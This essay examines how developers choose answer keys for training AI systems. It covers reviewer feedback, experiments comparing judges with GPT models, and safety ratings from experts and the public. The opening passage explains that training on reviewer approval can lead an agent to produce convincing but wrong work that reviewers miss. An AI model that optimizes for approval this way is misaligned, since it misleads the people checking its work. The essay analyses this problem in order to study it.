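Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, 90 obvious and ten subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 82 in all. After training on their feedback, the agent makes only nine obvious errors but still makes the ten subtle ones. Reviewers now find about nine of the 19. The work has improved, since about ten errors get past the reviewers instead of 18. But a developer who still believes that reviewers catch 82% of errors will conclude that only about two got through.

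The number of subtle errors stays the same in this example, but it could also grow, because an agent earns as much approval for a convincing mistake as for a correct result. If reviewers share a misconception, work that agrees with it will look right to all of them, and training will favour that work over a correct result they find implausible. An estimate of ε made before training would then be too low for the work reviewers see afterwards.

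## Questions that no outcome can settle

Some questions have answers that aren't known yet. It can take a year to learn whether a radiologist's negative result was wrong, and forecasters in the existential-risk tournament will wait until 2030 for more of their results. Developers can use experts' answers in the meantime, mark them as provisional, and replace them once results meet the conditions for an override.

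Other outcomes can never be known, such as whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, or whether a patient would have woken if doctors had kept him on life support. These are still questions of fact, so if every judge in a city considers the defendant dangerous, their agreement is evidence that he is dangerous but doesn't make him so.

No record of later events could show how much money a man should receive for losing the use of his legs, because the answer depends on a norm or a value. Questions like this are the only ones where experts or the public can claim that their judgment makes an answer correct, rather than just being evidence for it. The claim is strong for conventions, such as the 10% threshold that doctors chose for diagnosing multiple myeloma. It is weaker for moral questions, because a whole society can be wrong about what is fair, as most people now think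 past societies were about slavery. But developers can't measure that kind of error, so somebody's judgment has to go into the answer key.

### Two experiments with federal judges

Law is a good test case because lawyers disagree about whether a legal dispute has a correct answer that judges can miss. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge got one of four versions of the case, which differed in whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

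Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the lower court's decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. Only 31 judges took part, so the gap comes to about seven votes. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but its true size is uncertain, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

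Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make it decide more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

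Their later study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. A passenger had been hurt while a friend was driving, and the judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. The choice affected whether a cap on damages applied.

Klerman and Spamann made eight versions of the case by varying three things. They told some judges that they sat in Wyoming, which applies a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. They told the others that they sat in South Dakota, which applies a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. They also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas and the people involved lived in Nebraska, or the reverse, and which side seemed more sympathetic.

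GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion the standard allows.

Sympathy for a party can't explain the judges' low score, because Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that it affected these decisions. The judges scored 52%, about what they would get by tossing a coin between the two possible answers. A fixed preference would produce almost the same score, because a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right only in the half of the versions where the law did not cap it.

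There is some evidence of such a preference. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), Klerman and Spamann report that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Klerman also found some bias towards plaintiffs in real vehicle-accident cases (*Bias in Choice of Law*), so the preference is probably not just a product of the experiment.

### Bias or discretion

The war crimes judges may have shared a bias with laypeople, who also find it hard to rule against someone they like, or they may have been using discretion that is part of a judge's job.

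The judges' written reasons support the first reading, because they discuss the precedent and policy but never mention the defendant's character. If judges may properly weigh character, they can say so, and the other side can reply. Posner complained in a 2026 lecture that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, as reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, and the same complaint could be made about these judges' opinions.

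Some judges also deny that they may depart from the law to reach a better result. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge interviewed in Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), says that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She adds that bankruptcy judges have limited power to do what is fair.

Posner and Saran lean towards discretion, arguing that judges' apparent weakness is a strength because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results. The precedent in the war crimes case was also weak, so giving it little weight may have been correct even under a strict reading of the law.

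Their other argument is that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, who are worse judges. This assumes that the professionals were right. They are surely better than students at most of a judge's work, but that doesn't show they were better at this particular judgment. Police officers' experience likewise didn't show that they knew more than prisoners about the signs of lying.

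The two readings rest on different ideas of what law is. Calling the judges biased assumes that statutes and precedents settle the answer, or at least that they rule out the defendant's character as a reason. On that assumption, the judges can all be wrong together, as doctors can about a mammogram. Defending the judges assumes both that the law lets them weigh fairness and that the sympathetic facts bore on what was fair. Someone could accept the first of these and reject the second, because a judge may have the power to show mercy and still misuse it on a defendant who merely seems pleasant.

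A more radical view is that the law is whatever courts do. On this view, judges as a group can never be wrong about the law, and GPT-4o failed because it didn't match them. But if judges rule differently on similar cases, a developer has no clear answer key. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar criminal cases and found that rulings agreed 76% of the time when the same judge made both, but only about 55% of the time when different judges did.

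That result suggests judges differ in their values or prejudices, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. If every judge leaned towards the same ruling and gave it in 65% of cases, two judges deciding independently would agree 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 55% of the time.

### What evidence could help

If the judges were using discretion, we would expect them to depart from the law more often where it leaves them room. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. In their summary for a blog post of the same title by Lutzi (2023), they write that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to apply the old fixed rule instead. This looks more like habit or misunderstanding than deliberate discretion, although 61 judges spread over eight versions were too few to reveal a moderate difference between rule and standard.

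Researchers could also vary the details that make a defendant sympathetic. Remorse is arguably relevant to some legal decisions, but sharing a hometown with the judge is not. If both moved judges equally, discretion would be a poor explanation. The magistrates changed their awards after reading an irrelevant $75,000 figure, which shows that judges do respond to things no theory of law would count as relevant.

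Another test would be to show judges the pattern in their own decisions and ask whether they stand by it. A judge willing to write "I gave weight to his character" in an opinion is claiming discretion, but embarrassment at the pattern would be closer to admitting a mistake. These tests would not establish what the law is, but they could show whether judges' behaviour fits the defence others make of it.

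Comparing models with the public is of limited help. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Each experiment used a short case in which a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances. People balanced the two, but the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide justly.

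People therefore weigh justice against rules, while these models mostly didn't. That difference alone doesn't make the human habit a misconception, because people can share good habits as well as bad ones. Katz and Zamir also found that the models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would decide, but Posner and Saran had little success with similar instructions.

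The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, but that doesn't necessarily make them a better source of labels. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three language models graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the people's combined view (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the models were consistent but not valid. The second part of that conclusion is not well supported, because people who agree so little don't provide much of a standard for validity.

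Some judges have asked language models what a word in a law or contract ordinarily means. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom asked models about "landscaping" in one case and "physically restrained" in another. How people use a word is a matter of fact, but models measure it imperfectly. In one dataset that *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalysed, models' answers differed from the average person's by 20 to 24 percentage points, about as much as a typical individual's did.

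In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen dispute the claim that such evidence can take judges' subjective choices out of interpretation. They have a point even if the measurements are perfect. A survey might show that 95% of people call an ambulance a vehicle, but it wouldn't show whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to an ambulance collecting an injured child. Somebody first has to decide whether the word's ordinary meaning or the ban's purpose should count for more.

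### Safety labels from experts and the public

Developers face the same mixture of facts and norms when they label chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared two sets of labels for 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. One set came from trust-and-safety experts, the staff who typically write a company's rules for such labels. The other came from 123 Americans of varied age, race and education, who each rated every conversation. Wang and colleagues dropped 19 of these raters for careless or inconsistent answers, leaving 104.

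| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the public raters: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Most of the public raters: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts called half of the conversations unsafe, about twice as many as the public majority did. The usual practice would treat the experts' labels as the gold standard and count the public as wrong on 34% of the conversations. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the two groups have different kinds of expertise. Experts know the company's policies, while the public knows from their own lives what people find harmful.

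This argument is convincing for some of the labels. Agreement between the experts and the public raters was lowest, at 0.13, on whether a conversation broke company policy. In one case the experts marked a cheerful exchange about Fourth of July fireworks as unsafe because it discussed regulated goods. If the company's policy covers fireworks, the experts are right about the policy, whatever the public raters think.

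Company policy doesn't settle whether a remark is demeaning. In another conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied enthusiastically. The experts called this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latino raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters. The majority label would therefore depend on who was recruited. About 49% of a panel that was 80% White and 20% Black would call the reply unsafe, compared with about 58% of a panel with equal numbers of White and Black raters.

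The argument about different expertise doesn't apply to misinformation, another reason raters could give. Whether a chatbot's claim about vaccines is false doesn't depend on company policy or anyone's experience of harm, and both groups could be wrong about it. Agreement on misinformation was only 0.22, so at least one group must have made many mistakes, but the labels alone can't show which.

### When to keep the spread of answers

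A spread of answers is worth keeping when it reflects differences in people's values or experience. It can then tell a developer how many people a reply would hurt, and which people, which a single label hides. Suppose a share q of users would find a reply harmful, each suffering a harm H, and blocking the reply would cost each of the others C. Blocking does more good than harm when

qH > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(C + H).

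If showing a reply to someone it harms is four times as bad as withholding it from someone it doesn't, the developer should block any reply that more than 20% of people find harmful. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 16% of raters called a conversation about face masks unsafe, so the developer would allow it. A reply that 30% called unsafe would be blocked, although a majority vote would label both safe. Another developer could apply a different threshold to the same ratings. The overall share can be low even when a reply harms many people in a small group, so the developer should also keep the figures for each group.

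A single label is better than a spread of raters' answers when somebody has the authority to settle the question, as with a company's own policy, or when the spread comes from slips or misreadings, which averaging or discussion can reduce. On a factual question, a spread can describe raters' uncertainty, but it shouldn't make a false answer count as a legitimate point of view. For example, the claim that liars avoid eye contact is still false if half of a panel believes it.

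### Splitting a mixed question

Many disputed labels combine a factual question with a question of value. Researchers have changed their view on whether a witness's confidence predicts accuracy as better evidence came in, but data can't settle how much risk of convicting an innocent person a court should accept.

Suppose a case rests entirely on one identification, which has a probability p of being right. If convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when

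p > k/(k + 1).

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means k = 10, a court needs p to be above 91% to convict. Someone who sets k at 30 needs 97%. If studies of similar witnesses put p at 95%, people using these two values of k will disagree about the verdict, and further study of witnesses can reconcile them only by moving p out of the range between their thresholds. If better data lowered p to 85%, for example, both would acquit.

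Asking people only for a verdict hides whether they disagree about facts or values, and it lets a shared misconception pass as a value. A voter might want courts to exclude all eyewitness evidence because she believes that confident witnesses are wrong 40% of the time, even under good conditions. She might change her mind if she learned the true rate. A developer can avoid this problem by asking people what a court should do if such witnesses were wrong 5%, 20% or 40% of the time, and then using the answer that fits the measured rate.

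The same approach would work for a safety label. The table divides the fireworks conversation into questions that need different sources.

| Question | What can answer it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is someone who follows this advice to get burned? | Injury records | A probability |
| Does company policy forbid the topic? | The people responsible for the policy | One answer, with the date of the policy |
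| Do users find the reply upsetting? | The users themselves | The spread, by group |
| How much risk of injury is acceptable? | Whoever has authority to decide, after hearing those affected | The chosen limit, with any dissent |

Whether users are upset is a factual question, even though the evidence consists of opinions, because the question is about their reactions. The answer doesn't settle whether the company ought to avoid upsetting them, which is a question about values.

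Some words are hard to split into description and judgment. Calling a driver "negligent" both describes what he did and condemns it, and people may disagree about where the description ends. Splitting the label still narrows the dispute, because they can agree on his speed and the state of the road before they argue about how careful a driver has to be.

A developer building a legal assistant could likewise ask the model separately what the statutes and precedents imply and whether the result would be just. Katz and Zamir found that models answer whichever of these questions they are told to. This is a serious defect in a judge, but it makes the two answers easier to obtain separately. A human judge would still have to decide how much weight to give each answer, and could explain that choice in the written opinion.
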